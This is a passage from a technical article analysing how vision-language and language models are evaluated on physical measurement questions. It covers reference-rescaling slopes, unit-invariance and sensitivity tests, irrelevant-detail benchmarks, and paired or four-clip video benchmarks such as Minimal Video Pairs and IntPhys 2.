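| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 16% | 28.0 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
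| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.90 | 29% | 32.2 | 52.6 | 37.1 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 30% | 23.4 | 50.2 | 39.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.83 | 33% | 24.5 | 40.1 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 38% | 26.9 | 42.0 | 33.9 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.71 | 38% | 25.3 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.71 | 35% | 23.6 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 23.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.69 | 39% | 26.7 | 45.4 | 34.1 | 24.7 |

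The median slopes lie between 0.69 and 0.94, much closer to 1 than to 0, so the claim that models ignore the reference is too strong. They follow it partly, and on some questions hardly at all. Li and colleagues describe the supplied values as "soft hints", which fits these results better than their statement that the answers stay near the original magnitudes.

The median slope of 0.7 probably reflects a mixture, in which a model's answers follow the number almost completely on many questions and barely react to it on others. A model with a slope of about 0.7 on every question would score zero at α = 0.01, as in the worked example above, but the eight models scored between 17.1 and 29.5 there. Some of those points may come from answers that were too small at the nominal scale and so happened to fit the smaller reference, but a mixture is the more likely explanation, which the share of questions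 with slopes below 0.5 also suggests.

Every model scored highest when the references had their true values. GPT-5.1 lost 15 points when the references were multiplied by 0.3 and 8 points when they were tripled, although neither change makes the measurement harder. Each of the eight models lost between 4 and 21 points on average across the six altered scales. This loss roughly measures how much of a model's ordinary score depended on the objects having their usual dimensions.

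The models also become much harder to tell apart when the reference is altered. Their scores span 25 points at the nominal scale but only 9 on average at the other scales. GPT-5.1 leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 points with true references and by 0.7 with altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks seventh of eight with true references, but it has the highest slope, and its accuracy hardly depends on α. A leaderboard based on true references would therefore rank it below models that use the supplied number less.

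These results come from 159 questions about only 24 videos, so differences of a few points between models could be due to chance. Tan and colleagues did not test the strongest recent systems, such as GPT-6 Astra, whose slopes may be higher.

#### Where the slope is low

The slopes vary far more between kinds of question than between models. The pooled column gives the median over all eight models' fits.

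| | Questions | Pooled | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the video** | | | | |
| Internet footage | 29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Laboratory recording | 38 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Simulation | 74 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Simulation, background removed | 18 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| **Reference and target** | | | | |
| Size from a size | 34 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Speed or acceleration from a size | 41 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
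| Speed or acceleration from a speed or acceleration | 18 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Size from a speed | 41 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Size from an acceleration | 25 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

A slope of 0.09 means that a tenfold change in the supplied acceleration changes the answer by only 23%. The original claim that models ignore the reference is nearly true for these questions. These questions make up about a sixth of the set, and a median for the whole benchmark doesn't show their low slopes.

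This probably has two causes. To convert an acceleration into a scale, a model has to measure the object's position at three moments and take differences twice, which magnifies small errors. The model can also recall the object's usual size instead of calculating it, and usual size is a better guide than usual speed. The second cause would explain why the slope is 0.90 when the model estimates motion from a size but only 0.64 when it estimates a size from a speed, even though both conversions require measuring one size and one speed in pixels.

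Internet footage has the lowest slopes of the four sources. GLM-4.6V reached 0.13 on it, compared with 0.73 on laboratory recordings. There are 29 questions about internet clips, and the mix of question types could account for part of the difference. The published breakdown doesn't separate the effect of question type from that of footage source.

### The 5,670 m car

A high slope is not proof that a model measured anything. When Li and colleagues made the yellow car 5,670 m long, ChatGPT-5.1 calculated its answer of 2,268 m from a remembered ratio of width to length. With the true length it had answered 2.436 m, so the slope is

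s = log(2,268 ÷ 2.436) ÷ log(1,000) = 0.99

This answer therefore passes a slope test as almost perfectly faithful, and it also passes MRA, even though the model had stopped using the pixels. The equivariance error is only 0.03 dex because the ratio the model remembered happened to be close to the ratio on the screen.

The same model's answers about the car's speed show the reverse. It gave 5.2 m/s with the true length and 9,655 m/s with the altered one, when the correct values were 5.07 and 5,070. The slope is 1.09, so the model followed the supplied length here too, and even overshot. But its second answer implied that the car covered 1.7 of its own lengths per second, instead of 0.9. That answer scored zero because the model mismeasured the video, not because it neglected the reference. The mistake does show up in the equivariance error, which is 0.27 dex.

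Changing the number in the text tests only whether the model uses that number, so testing whether it uses the pixels requires changing the picture. Meivar and colleagues resized objects in their photographs, but they supplied no reference, so no single response was correct. With a reference, stretching the yellow car's on-screen width from 58 to 81 pixels while leaving its length at 135 would raise the correct answer from 2.44 m to 3.40 m. A model that multiplies the supplied length by 0.4 would still output 2.27 m.

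### Should a model believe in a 5,670 m car?

Li and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of this case. In the supplement, they criticize the model for abandoning the number it was given. On the project website, they call its arithmetic consistent but criticize it for not noticing that the scale is impossible. The model should accept 5,670 m by the first standard but object to it by the second.

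A model has good reason to object to the supplied length. No car is 5,670 m long, but the yellow car is 5,670 mm long, so by far the most likely explanation is that someone wrote the wrong unit. An assistant that answered 2.43 m would be right about the car but would score zero. Several of the ten factors in QuantiPhy's test, including 0.001, 0.01 and 100, also look like slips between millimetres, centimetres and metres. The prompt that Li and colleagues show for this case includes no instruction to accept strange values.

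Other research treats following a wrong value as the mistake. *ClashEval* (2024) tested whether language models keep their own answer or adopt one from a supplied text. When the model's own answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%, which the benchmark counts as bias towards the context. When only the text was right, both models kept their own wrong answer 4% of the time.

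*ClashEval* uses factual questions, though, and a document can be wrong about a fact. QuantiPhy's question begins "Given that", which sets a premise, much as a textbook problem might specify a frictionless table. In an article from Stanford HAI, the QuantiPhy researchers suggest that a person might reason in proportion to the new length. That is plausible but untested, because their human participants saw only true references.

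#### Rejecting a number and compromising with it

Doubt about the reference could also justify giving it less weight without rejecting it. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) formalizes this for a choice between two answers, one supported by the text and the other by the image. Each source adds evidence to the log odds, and a less reliable source adds less. For numerical estimates, *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) finds that language models' behavior is generally consistent with this kind of weighting, although accurate models don't always combine their sources well.

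In this framework, the response slope equals w, the weight on the measured value when the formula given earlier combines it with a typical one. Multiplying the reference by α multiplies the measured value by α and leaves the typical value unchanged, so log ŷ rises by w × log α. The slope would be 0.7 if the measurement's error were about two thirds as large as the natural variation among such objects, which is reasonable for an ordinary car of ordinary length.

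But as with the basketball, the formula suits only ordinary cases. If a car is said to be 5,670 m long, either the number is a mistake and the width is 2.43 m, or it is meant to be taken as given and the width is 2,430 m. A slope of 0.7 would give about 306 m, which is wrong on both readings. At extreme factors, the implausibility of the number can therefore justify a slope near 0, but not an intermediate one.

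The models didn't usually follow the number until it became absurd and then ignore it. On a single question, a model that ignored the number beyond a factor of ten in either direction would have a slope of 0.24 and an R² of 0.24, but the median R² for the eight models was between 0.81 and 0.96. This pattern could still be common among the questions with low slopes, because the median doesn't measure how well the line fits those questions.

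#### Telling the model to trust the reference

Tan and colleagues anticipated the objection by instructing every model to trust the reference values "even when they differ from typical real-world magnitudes". A model that lowers its answer because a billiard ball 1.1 m wide seems unlikely is not following that instruction. This largely answers the objection for the eight slopes, but not for Li and colleagues' experiment, where the scores may reflect both neglect of the supplied values and reasonable doubt about them.

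The results are also evidence against disbelief as the main cause. Six of the eight models lost between 15 and 27 points at α = 0.3, where the yellow car would be 1.7 m long, about the size of a large toy. If disbelief were the main cause, their accuracy should have kept falling steeply as the references became more absurd. But between α = 0.3 and α = 0.01, GPT-5.1 lost only another 6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 23.4 to 29.5, possibly by chance.

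Tan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on simulated videos of sliding blocks, which have no usual size. Its median slope was 0.66, twice its slope on QuantiPhy. The difference fits the idea that models' answers shift towards typical values when objects are familiar, though the two sets of videos differ in other ways. Even for the blocks, the model's answers reflected only part of the change in the reference, although few reference values would be implausible for a block.

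The published slopes all come from runs that included the instruction, so how much it helped is unknown. *CounterCount* (2026) suggests that such warnings can matter. It tested 16 vision-language models on counting the parts of familiar things, and accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on pictures with an altered number of parts. Most of the wrong answers were the usual number. Telling the models that counts might be unusual made them rely more on the picture. If a similar warning raises the response slope, models that don't receive it use the supplied reference less than the slopes of 0.69 to 0.94 suggest. Running the same questions with and without the instruction would measure the difference.

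## Changes that should leave the answer the same

A car that is 5.67 m long is also 567 cm long. If a question gives the length in centimetres instead of metres, the car's width is still 2.44 m, and a model that uses the length properly should give the same answer to both versions. An invariance test makes a harmless change like this and compares the answers.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced invariance tests for language-processing models, and directional expectation tests, in which the answer should change in a known way. One invariance test swapped the place names in tweets about airlines, which shouldn't affect whether a tweet counts as positive or negative, but one commercial system failed 20.8% of the time. Multiplying the reference by α is a directional test in which the answer should change by an exact factor.

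Both kinds of test work without an answer key because they compare a model's answers with each other. The idea comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in a 1998 report, reissued online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), and were especially interested in programs whose correct output is hard to establish. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers, which must return the same result for a number and its negative, whatever that result is. For questions about video, comparing answers in this way means that nobody has to measure the real objects.

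However, the change must not alter the correct answer. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, and 18% of the tests reported a failure. The group checked 937 of these failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real. In some of the others, a paraphrase had changed the meaning of the text. This problem is easier to avoid in physics because unit conversions are exact and a formula shows which quantities matter.

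### Why a guess can pass

A model that answers 1.8 m for every car will score perfectly on a test that converts the inputs to centimetres. Invariance tests can't detect a model that ignores the supplied number, so evaluators need to combine them with questions where changing the number changes the correct answer.

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 vision-language models on videos in which, for example, someone pours liquid into a differently shaped glass. They asked the models whether the amount was still the same. The amount stayed the same in 192 videos and changed in 192 matched ones. Models that did better on the first set tended to do worse on the second, with a correlation of −0.51.

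Many models seem to answer "the same" by default. Luo and colleagues replaced the videos with blank images for 62 of the models. On questions where "the same" was correct, the models gave that answer 85.7% of the time, compared with about 60% when they saw the real videos. If a test had contained only these questions, the models would therefore have scored higher with blank images than with the videos.

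Luo and colleagues also counted how often a model got both questions in a matched pair right, so a model that always answers "the same" scores zero. On this measure, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%. People answered about 98% of the individual questions correctly. Someone choosing at random among three options would get both questions right 11% of the time, so up to 30 models may have done better than chance. Luo and colleagues instead put chance at 33.3% and name only three models that exceed it.

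### The same length in another unit

Tan and colleagues rewrote the reference in millimetres or kilometres and compared each answer with the model's answer to the original question. An answer counts as the same if it changed by less than about 2%.

| Model | New unit | Questions | Same answer | Changed more than twofold | Median change, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | mm | 92 | 13% | 40% | 1.7 |
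| Gemini 2.5 Flash | km | 101 | 19% | 41% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | mm | 98 | 30% | 58% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | km | 108 | 29% | 48% | 1.7 |

A model that always recalled an object's usual size would not have changed its answers. These two models evidently do something else on most questions, but it is not a reliable calculation.

When a change of units changes a model's answer, one possible cause is faulty conversion. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five language models 1,000 text problems with the quantities restated in a smaller unit, and asked for the answer in the original unit. Three versions of Qwen3.5 got at least 99.7% right and GPT-OSS-20B got 97.1%. Mistral Small 4 got only 69.9%, and 265 of its 301 errors were off by an exact power of ten. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 cm each, it correctly calculated 3,630 cm and then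 answered 3,630 m.

Most of these models can therefore convert units in a text problem. Tan and colleagues tested different models, but conversion errors also don't fit the typical change in the video answers. Confusing millimetres with centimetres changes an answer by a factor of 10, whereas the median changes were by factors of 1.5 to 2.7. Such errors could still explain some of the larger changes.

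Models may also respond to a number and its unit separately, without combining them into one length. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, which tested language models on comparisons such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, treated as separate cues, predicted which quantity a model would choose. Rewriting 1 cm as 10 mm makes the number larger and the unit smaller. If the two effects don't cancel exactly, the answer will change by some factor other than 1 or 10. The study covered only comparisons in text, so applying its finding to video is a conjecture.

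The simplest explanation is that the models give different answers each time. Researchers can rule this out by repeating the identical prompt before they test a reworded one. *FormInv* (2026) does this for nine models that judge mathematical statements, and finds almost no variation at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes randomness. Those answers are only true or false, though, and a numerical estimate from a video can vary more. Tan and colleagues note that the online models' responses vary somewhat even at temperature 0, but they don't report how much the answers change when the same prompt is repeated with its units unchanged. Their figures therefore show that the answers are unstable, but not that changing the unit is the cause.

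Instability of this size is easy to miss in a rescaling test. If Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median change by a factor of 1.7 between two answers means that single answers typically scatter by a factor of about 1.7. Tan and colleagues' seven values of α span a factor of 10,000, so a straight line fitted to such answers would still have an R² of about 0.97, close to the model's actual median of 0.96. The model can therefore follow the reference closely on average and still be far off on any one question.

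The parser can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. When Atta-Duncan wrote numbers in scientific notation, the five models appeared to solve between 0.5% and 34.7% of the problems, because the parser rejected answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴. After he made the parser accept that notation, they scored between 88.6% and 99.6%. Tan and colleagues' parser handles scientific notation, which matters for the test in kilometres, where the diameter of a billiard ball becomes 0.0000574 km.

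### Sensitivity exponents

Instead of rewriting a quantity, researchers can change one that has no effect on the outcome. For Tan and colleagues' sliding block, with starting speed v and friction coefficient μ, the stopping distance is d = v²/(2μg). Taking logarithms gives

log d = 2 log v − log μ − log g − log 2

The number in front of each logarithm is that quantity's sensitivity exponent. Multiplying the quantity by k multiplies the distance by k raised to the exponent. A block that starts 1.5 times as fast slides 1.5² = 2.25 times as far, and one with 1.5 times the friction slides two thirds as far. The exponent for the mass m is 0. The friction force on the block is μmg, so its deceleration is μg regardless of mass, and a heavier block stops after the same distance.

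Tan and colleagues raised or lowered one quantity at a time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. They checked the simulator against the formulas for 25 combinations of outcome and quantity, and in 23 of them the measured exponent was within 0.01 of the exact one.

They then asked about each change in two ways, once for a ratio and once for an answer in metres. The ratio version states every quantity. The metres version includes the video and one reference length but omits gravity and all speeds. They compared each answer in metres with the model's own answer for the unchanged scene, so the correct ratio between the two is exactly 1 when the exponent is zero.

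| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio version, exponent not zero: correct factor | 86% of 160 | 84% of 156 |
| Ratio version, exponent zero: no change | 100% of 87 | 100% of 87 |
| Metres version, exponent zero: changed by less than 2% | 0% of 37 | 13% of 31 |
| Metres version, exponent zero: changed by more than a tenth | 95% of 37 | 77% of 31 |

A model could get the perfect scores in the second row by always answering that nothing changes. But both models also gave the correct factor on most items where the outcome does change.

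#### Do the models know the law and fail to apply it?

Tan and colleagues conclude from the table that the two models have learned the relevant law but do not apply it when the answer has to be in metres. The metres version is harder, because without v and g a model can't calculate v²/(2μg) and has to measure the distance in the video. That difficulty alone doesn't justify changing the answer when the mass is doubled. If the mass has no effect, a model that applied the law would only have to measure the distance already visible in the video.

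It is doubtful, though, that a model would get the same result if it repeated a measurement. Tan and colleagues write that a model's measurement error cancels when they compare its two answers. This is true if the model misjudges the distance by the same factor both times. But if it estimates 0.4 m in one reply and 0.8 m in the next, the ratio is 2 even if the model correctly ignored the mass. The two models' answers changed by a median factor of about 2 when an irrelevant quantity changed, and by 1.5 to 2.7 when only the unit of the reference changed. Inconsistent measurement could therefore explain most of the failures in the metres version.

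The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the models can work out how an outcome scales, but their answers in metres don't follow that scaling. The experiment doesn't show whether they misapply the law or measure inconsistently. Asking about the unchanged scene several times would show how much the answers vary anyway. The direction of the changes would also help separate the two explanations. If a model treated heavier blocks as sliding further, its answers would increase with mass, whereas inconsistent measurement would move them both ways. A third version of the question could state every quantity and still ask for the distance in metres, so the model would have to give a length without measuring one.

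### Asking for the ratio and multiplying afterwards

If models handle ratios better than metres, one could ask for the ratio and have a program convert it. For the yellow car, the model would report a width of 0.43 car lengths, and the program would multiply that by 5.67 m. Tan and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B and the true references. The model's MRA was 14.0, about half the 27.3 it scored when asked directly for the answer.

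Asking for the ratio also tests invariance, because the car's width is 0.43 times its length whatever length the question gives. But when Tan and colleagues made the references ten times larger, Qwen3-VL-8B's ratios fell by a median factor of 8. If the model had divided a fixed size or speed by the supplied reference, they would have fallen by a factor of 10. With references ten times smaller, the ratios rose by a factor of only 1.3, which doesn't fit that explanation. In either case, the model did not get the ratio from the video alone.

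Accuracy may have dropped partly because the request is awkward. The reference and the answer often have different units, so the model might have to divide a speed in cm/s by a diameter in mm, which people rarely do. The two kinds of ratio also require different abilities. A model can work out from the formula that doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, but it has to measure the video to find that a car's width is 0.43 times its length. The failed remedy also suggests that measurement is the difficult part, at least for this model.

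### Irrelevant details in text problems

Problems in text involve no measurement, so there are fewer possible reasons for an answer to change. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) presents DECOY, a benchmark of 155 families of physics problems. Each family consists of four versions of one problem that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object moving at 6.0 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². The answer is ½ × 2.0 × 6.0² = 36 J in all four versions.

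For most families, a computer algebra program proves that the detail is irrelevant by solving the governing equation for the answer and listing the variables that remain. Here those are mass and speed, so floor area can't affect the answer. When the detail is a change of unit, the program instead checks that the conversion is exact. These checks avoid the false alarms that Terragni's group found, at least as far as the formula is concerned. They don't show that a reader would consider the detail irrelevant, and Mishra and colleagues have not yet run their planned check with human validators.

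Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.0 J to all four versions. Mishra and colleagues also looked at the probability p that the model assigned to the correct answer. They fed it that answer and read off how likely the model considered each piece of it. A family's sensitivity is the largest drop from the first version to any of the other three:

sensitivity = largest value of (ln p in the first version − ln p in another version)

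ln p is measured in nats. In the floor-area family, it was 1.03 nats lower at 80 m² than at 10 m², so the probability fell by a factor of e^1.03, or 2.8. A family counts as sensitive if ln p drops by at least 0.5 nats, which means the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 140 families. Mishra and colleagues kept the other 15 for a later test.

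| Irrelevant detail | Example | Families | Sensitive | Mean drop in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated quantity | Temperature of a wall beside a circular track | 35 | 34.3% | 0.5 |
| A quantity in the same unit as the answer | Torque of a separate machine | 100 | 53.0% | 1.3 |
| The same quantity in another unit | 200 W written as 0.2 kW | 5 | 100% | 9.0 |
| All | | 140 | 50.0% | 1.4 |

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive on 22.9% of the same families. Both models were sensitive on only 25 families, so the effect depends on the model as well as the problem.

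The 50.0% figure depends heavily on the threshold, because the median drop, 0.53 nats, is close to it. Measuring a family's sensitivity by the largest of three drops also raises the figure. If the four values of ln p scattered randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, about 45% of families would count as sensitive. Random scatter of that size can't explain the largest drops, which reach 13.8 nats, but many of the sensitive families may have shown only minor fluctuations.

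#### Numbers close to the answer

Some of the largest drops occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem, a force of 20 N acts at 60° on a lever 0.4 m long, which gives a torque of 6.928 N·m. A separate machine produces a torque of 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 N·m, depending on the version. Changing the machine's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m lowered Qwen's ln p by 10.03 nats. In another problem, the answer was a force of 18 N, and ln p fell by 2.30 nats when a nearby wall had a temperature of 18 °C. The matching number seems to have been enough to cause the drop, although the unit was different. Across 100 families, however, the correlation between how close the number was and how far ln p fell was only 0.07, so any effect is probably limited to near matches.

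The torque problem also shows that a drop in ln p doesn't always mean a loss of confidence. In the first version, ln p was −45.5, a probability of roughly 1 in 10²⁰, so Qwen already had no confidence in the correct answer. Its four answers were 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8 N·m. The most accurate, 6.84, came in the version with 6.9 and was 1.3% too small, which would earn full marks under MRA. Adding that irrelevant number therefore made Qwen's answer more accurate even though it lowered the probability of the exact answer. Llama gave the same wrong answer, 8 N·m, in every version, apparently because it left out the angle.

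#### Is lost confidence a failure?

In the floor-area family, Qwen's answer stayed correct, so an ordinary benchmark would have recorded no problem, but the correct answer became less probable. That drop can matter in practice. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so they would give the wrong answer more often, and a system that refers doubtful cases to a person would refer the wrong ones. The unneeded mention of the floor doesn't justify the drop, because all four versions include it and only the area changes.

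p is the probability of one exact piece of text. If Qwen had become more likely to write "36 J" instead of "36.0 J", p would have fallen even if the total probability of the two answers had stayed the same. Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would show whether this happened. Until that is done, a drop in p is a reason to examine a problem more closely, and the 50.0% is not an error rate.

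The five families with equivalent units are a special case. In one, a meter reads 200 W and the question asks for the power in watts, so the model only has to copy the number. The other versions give the power as 0.2 kW, 200 J/s or 200,000 mW. Changing 200 W to 0.2 kW lowered ln p by 13.55 nats. Eight of the ten such families that Mishra and colleagues had kept back were also sensitive, so the pattern is probably real. But copying is easier than converting, so a model can reasonably be more certain when the question already contains the answer. Atta-Duncan's results suggest that most models would still convert the number correctly.

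#### Inside the model, and other models

Mishra and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen's internal activations, before the model answers, whether a family would be sensitive. Given one sensitive and one insensitive family, it ranked the sensitive one higher 76% of the time. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next word did so 73% of the time, and with 135 families the difference could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, they disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, components that pass information between words. On 20 strongly sensitive families, this removed the drop and often reversed it. One head accounted for almost all of the effect. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed. The same procedure had no reliable effect in the other two models.

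Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are small models from 2024. The third model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason before answering, was sensitive on 27.1% of families. But Mishra and colleagues measured ln p before it had done any reasoning, so its final answers may be steadier than that figure suggests. *DAGGER* (2026) instead measures accuracy on Bengali maths word problems with irrelevant statements added. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points, while the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning seems to reduce the problem without removing it. But the best model in that comparison had only eight billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may be much harder to distract.

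## Paired and regenerated questions

Paired questions can catch a model that always gives the same answer, which invariance tests can't. Each pair consists of two nearly identical items with different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Pairing keeps the easily guessed questions that pruning would remove, and adds a partner for which the same guess is wrong.

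*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduces Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark of 55,000 multiple-choice questions. The two videos in each pair look alike and share a question, but have opposite answers. The videos come from nine sources, including first-person recordings, robot data and clips from cognitive science tests of intuitive physics. When the benchmark came out in June 2025, people scored 92.9% and the best open-source model scored 40.2%, compared with 25% for random choice.

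### How pair scoring treats a guesser

Call the options A and B, with A correct for the first video and B for the second. A model that can't tell the videos apart picks A with the same probability p both times, so

accuracy on single videos = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = 50%
share of pairs correct = p × (1 − p)

The first figure doesn't depend on p. The second is 25% at p = 0.5, 21% at p = 0.7, 9% at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 1. A model that nearly always gives the usual answer therefore scores worse than one that guesses at random.

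The launch score of 40.2% is compatible with quite different abilities. The model would get about this score if it could solve 20% of the pairs and guessed at random on each video in the rest. It would also get it if it could solve 40% of the pairs and gave the same answer to both videos in the rest. Scoring the videos one at a time would have given about 60% in the first case and 70% in the second.

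In June 2026, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues reported a much higher score on Minimal Video Pairs in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*. They used V-JEPA, a video encoder that turns a clip into numerical features, rather than a vision-language model. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on its features using labelled examples, and the classifier got 95.0% of pairs right. Because the encoder can't take questions as input, they kept only those that amount to asking whether an event is physically plausible. This selection and the labelled training mean the score isn't comparable with the 40.2%.

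A single-layer classifier that was given only the average of the features got 47.5%, while the classifier that reached 95.0% could follow the features over time. The encoder's features evidently contain the information needed to tell the videos apart, but a language model connected to them would not necessarily use it.

### Pairs on either side of a tipping point

The best evidence for a current general-purpose model comes from a different set of pairs. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) show a model two still images and ask what will happen next. In one task, a box sticks out over the edge of a desk and falls if more than half of it is unsupported. One image shows the box slightly before that point and the other shows it slightly past. Google's Gemini 4 Argon predicted both outcomes correctly in 87.3% of the 150 pairs of real-world scenes. The term "real-world" is used loosely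 here, because only 59 of the 300 images come from footage with a recorded outcome. The others are edited photographs or staged synthetic stills.

The researchers also tested eleven video generators, which continue the scene from a starting image instead of answering in words. The best one got 31.3% of the real-world pairs right, and none got more than 5.3% right on another 150 pairs from a simulator. The simulator scores are worse than chance, as the paper says, but pair scoring gives that result for any system that ignores the difference between the images. In 89% of the simulated pairs with clear outcomes, the generators showed the same outcome for both images. If the direction of the change had been random in the other 11%, they would have got 5.5% right.

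Pair scoring has a loophole for models that do the opposite and react to every visible change. A model that always gave the two images different answers, but in random order, would get half the pairs right, or twice the chance score. Luo, Yu and colleagues therefore added control images at equal steps. The unsupported share of the box might be 0.38, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.62, so only the middle step crosses the tipping point. They define

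selective sensitivity = how often the prediction changes on the middle step − how often it changes on an outer step

Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its prediction on 61% of middle steps and 15% of outer ones, a difference of 46 points. For the eleven generators, the difference was between −7 and +7 points, which is compatible with zero.

A pair score also depends on how far apart the designers place the two images. In a third test, they varied the position in 30 small steps per scene. Gemini 4 Argon was right on 74.2% of these images overall, but on only 12 of the 32 closest to the tipping point. Its accuracy didn't rise above 90% until eleven steps from that point. So it can tell a clearly unstable box from a clearly stable one, but it can't measure the overhang precisely.

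### Sets of four clips

In a pair of videos, a single visible feature may still give the answer away. If every impossible clip showed a ball passing through a brick, for example, a model could learn to answer "impossible" whenever it saw a brick. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, prevent this with sets of four simulated clips. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path:

| | Ball keeps its course | Ball changes course |
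|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

Half the clips with a brick are possible, and so are half the clips in which the ball keeps its course. A model therefore has to consider the brick and the ball's course together to do better than chance.

The main test has 253 such sets. People judged 96.4% of the clips correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four multimodal language models tested in 2025, judged 55.6% correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. The published figures are the best of up to a dozen or so runs per model, which favors the models slightly. If someone tossed a coin for each of the 1,012 clips in twelve separate runs, the best run would average about 52.6%, so the 52.3% scored by both Qwen-VL 2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no evidence of ability.

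These scores count each clip separately, so a model that calls everything possible gets 50%. Punzo and colleagues instead gave each clip a plausibility score and counted a set of four as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose two clips out of four, so a model that scored clips at random would succeed one time in six, and one that gave every clip the same score would never succeed. Their best result was 73.9%, from a classifier trained on the features of another encoder, VideoMAE.

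### What balanced accuracy hides

Many benchmarks have equal numbers of possible and impossible events, or average the accuracy on the two kinds. This balanced accuracy stops a model from scoring well by always answering "possible", but a score of 50% doesn't show whether the model always gave the same answer or guessed at random. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the two accuracies separately for IntPhys 2 and for GRASP Level 2, a set of 4,096 videos with yes/no questions about whether an event is physically possible.

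| Model | Benchmark | Plausible events | Implausible events | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | GRASP Level 2 | 94.5 | 2.2 | 48.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | GRASP Level 2 | 98.1 | 1.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | IntPhys 2 | 75.9 | 23.9 | 49.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | IntPhys 2 | 98.6 | 1.2 | 49.9 |

On GRASP, Qwen3-VL accepted 94.5% of the plausible events and 97.8% of the implausible ones, so its answers contained no useful information about plausibility. Its balanced accuracy was 48.4, close to what random guessing would score, because it gave almost every clip the same answer. If the test had scored plausible and implausible clips in pairs, the model could have got at most 2.2% of the pairs right, since it rejected only that share of the implausible clips.

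Wang and colleagues attribute this to training videos that mostly show physically possible events. If so, this is another learned prior, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same figures. Reversing the question so that "yes" means impossible would distinguish the two explanations.

They also propose a method that shows the model relevant physical rules from other videos. On GRASP, it raised Qwen3-VL's balanced accuracy to 58.0. Accuracy on implausible events rose from 2.2% to 49.6%, which looks far more impressive alone. The model said "yes" much less often, but it accepted 66.4% of plausible events and 50.4% of implausible ones, still a difference of only 16 points.

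### When a familiar cue points the wrong way

While pairs and sets of four make a cue useless, a cue-conflict test makes it misleading, so a model that relies on the cue should do worse than on ordinary questions. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. A point on level ground at distance Z appears f·H/Z below the horizon, where H is the camera's height and f is the lens constant used earlier. More distant objects on the ground therefore appear higher in a photograph, and a model can judge distance by that height.

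Existing benchmarks reward the assumption that the higher object is farther away. In the 428 CV-Bench questions where one object is clearly higher, that object is also farther away 85% of the time. On EmbSpatial-Bench, which uses indoor scenes, the large open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B got 73.3% right when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower.

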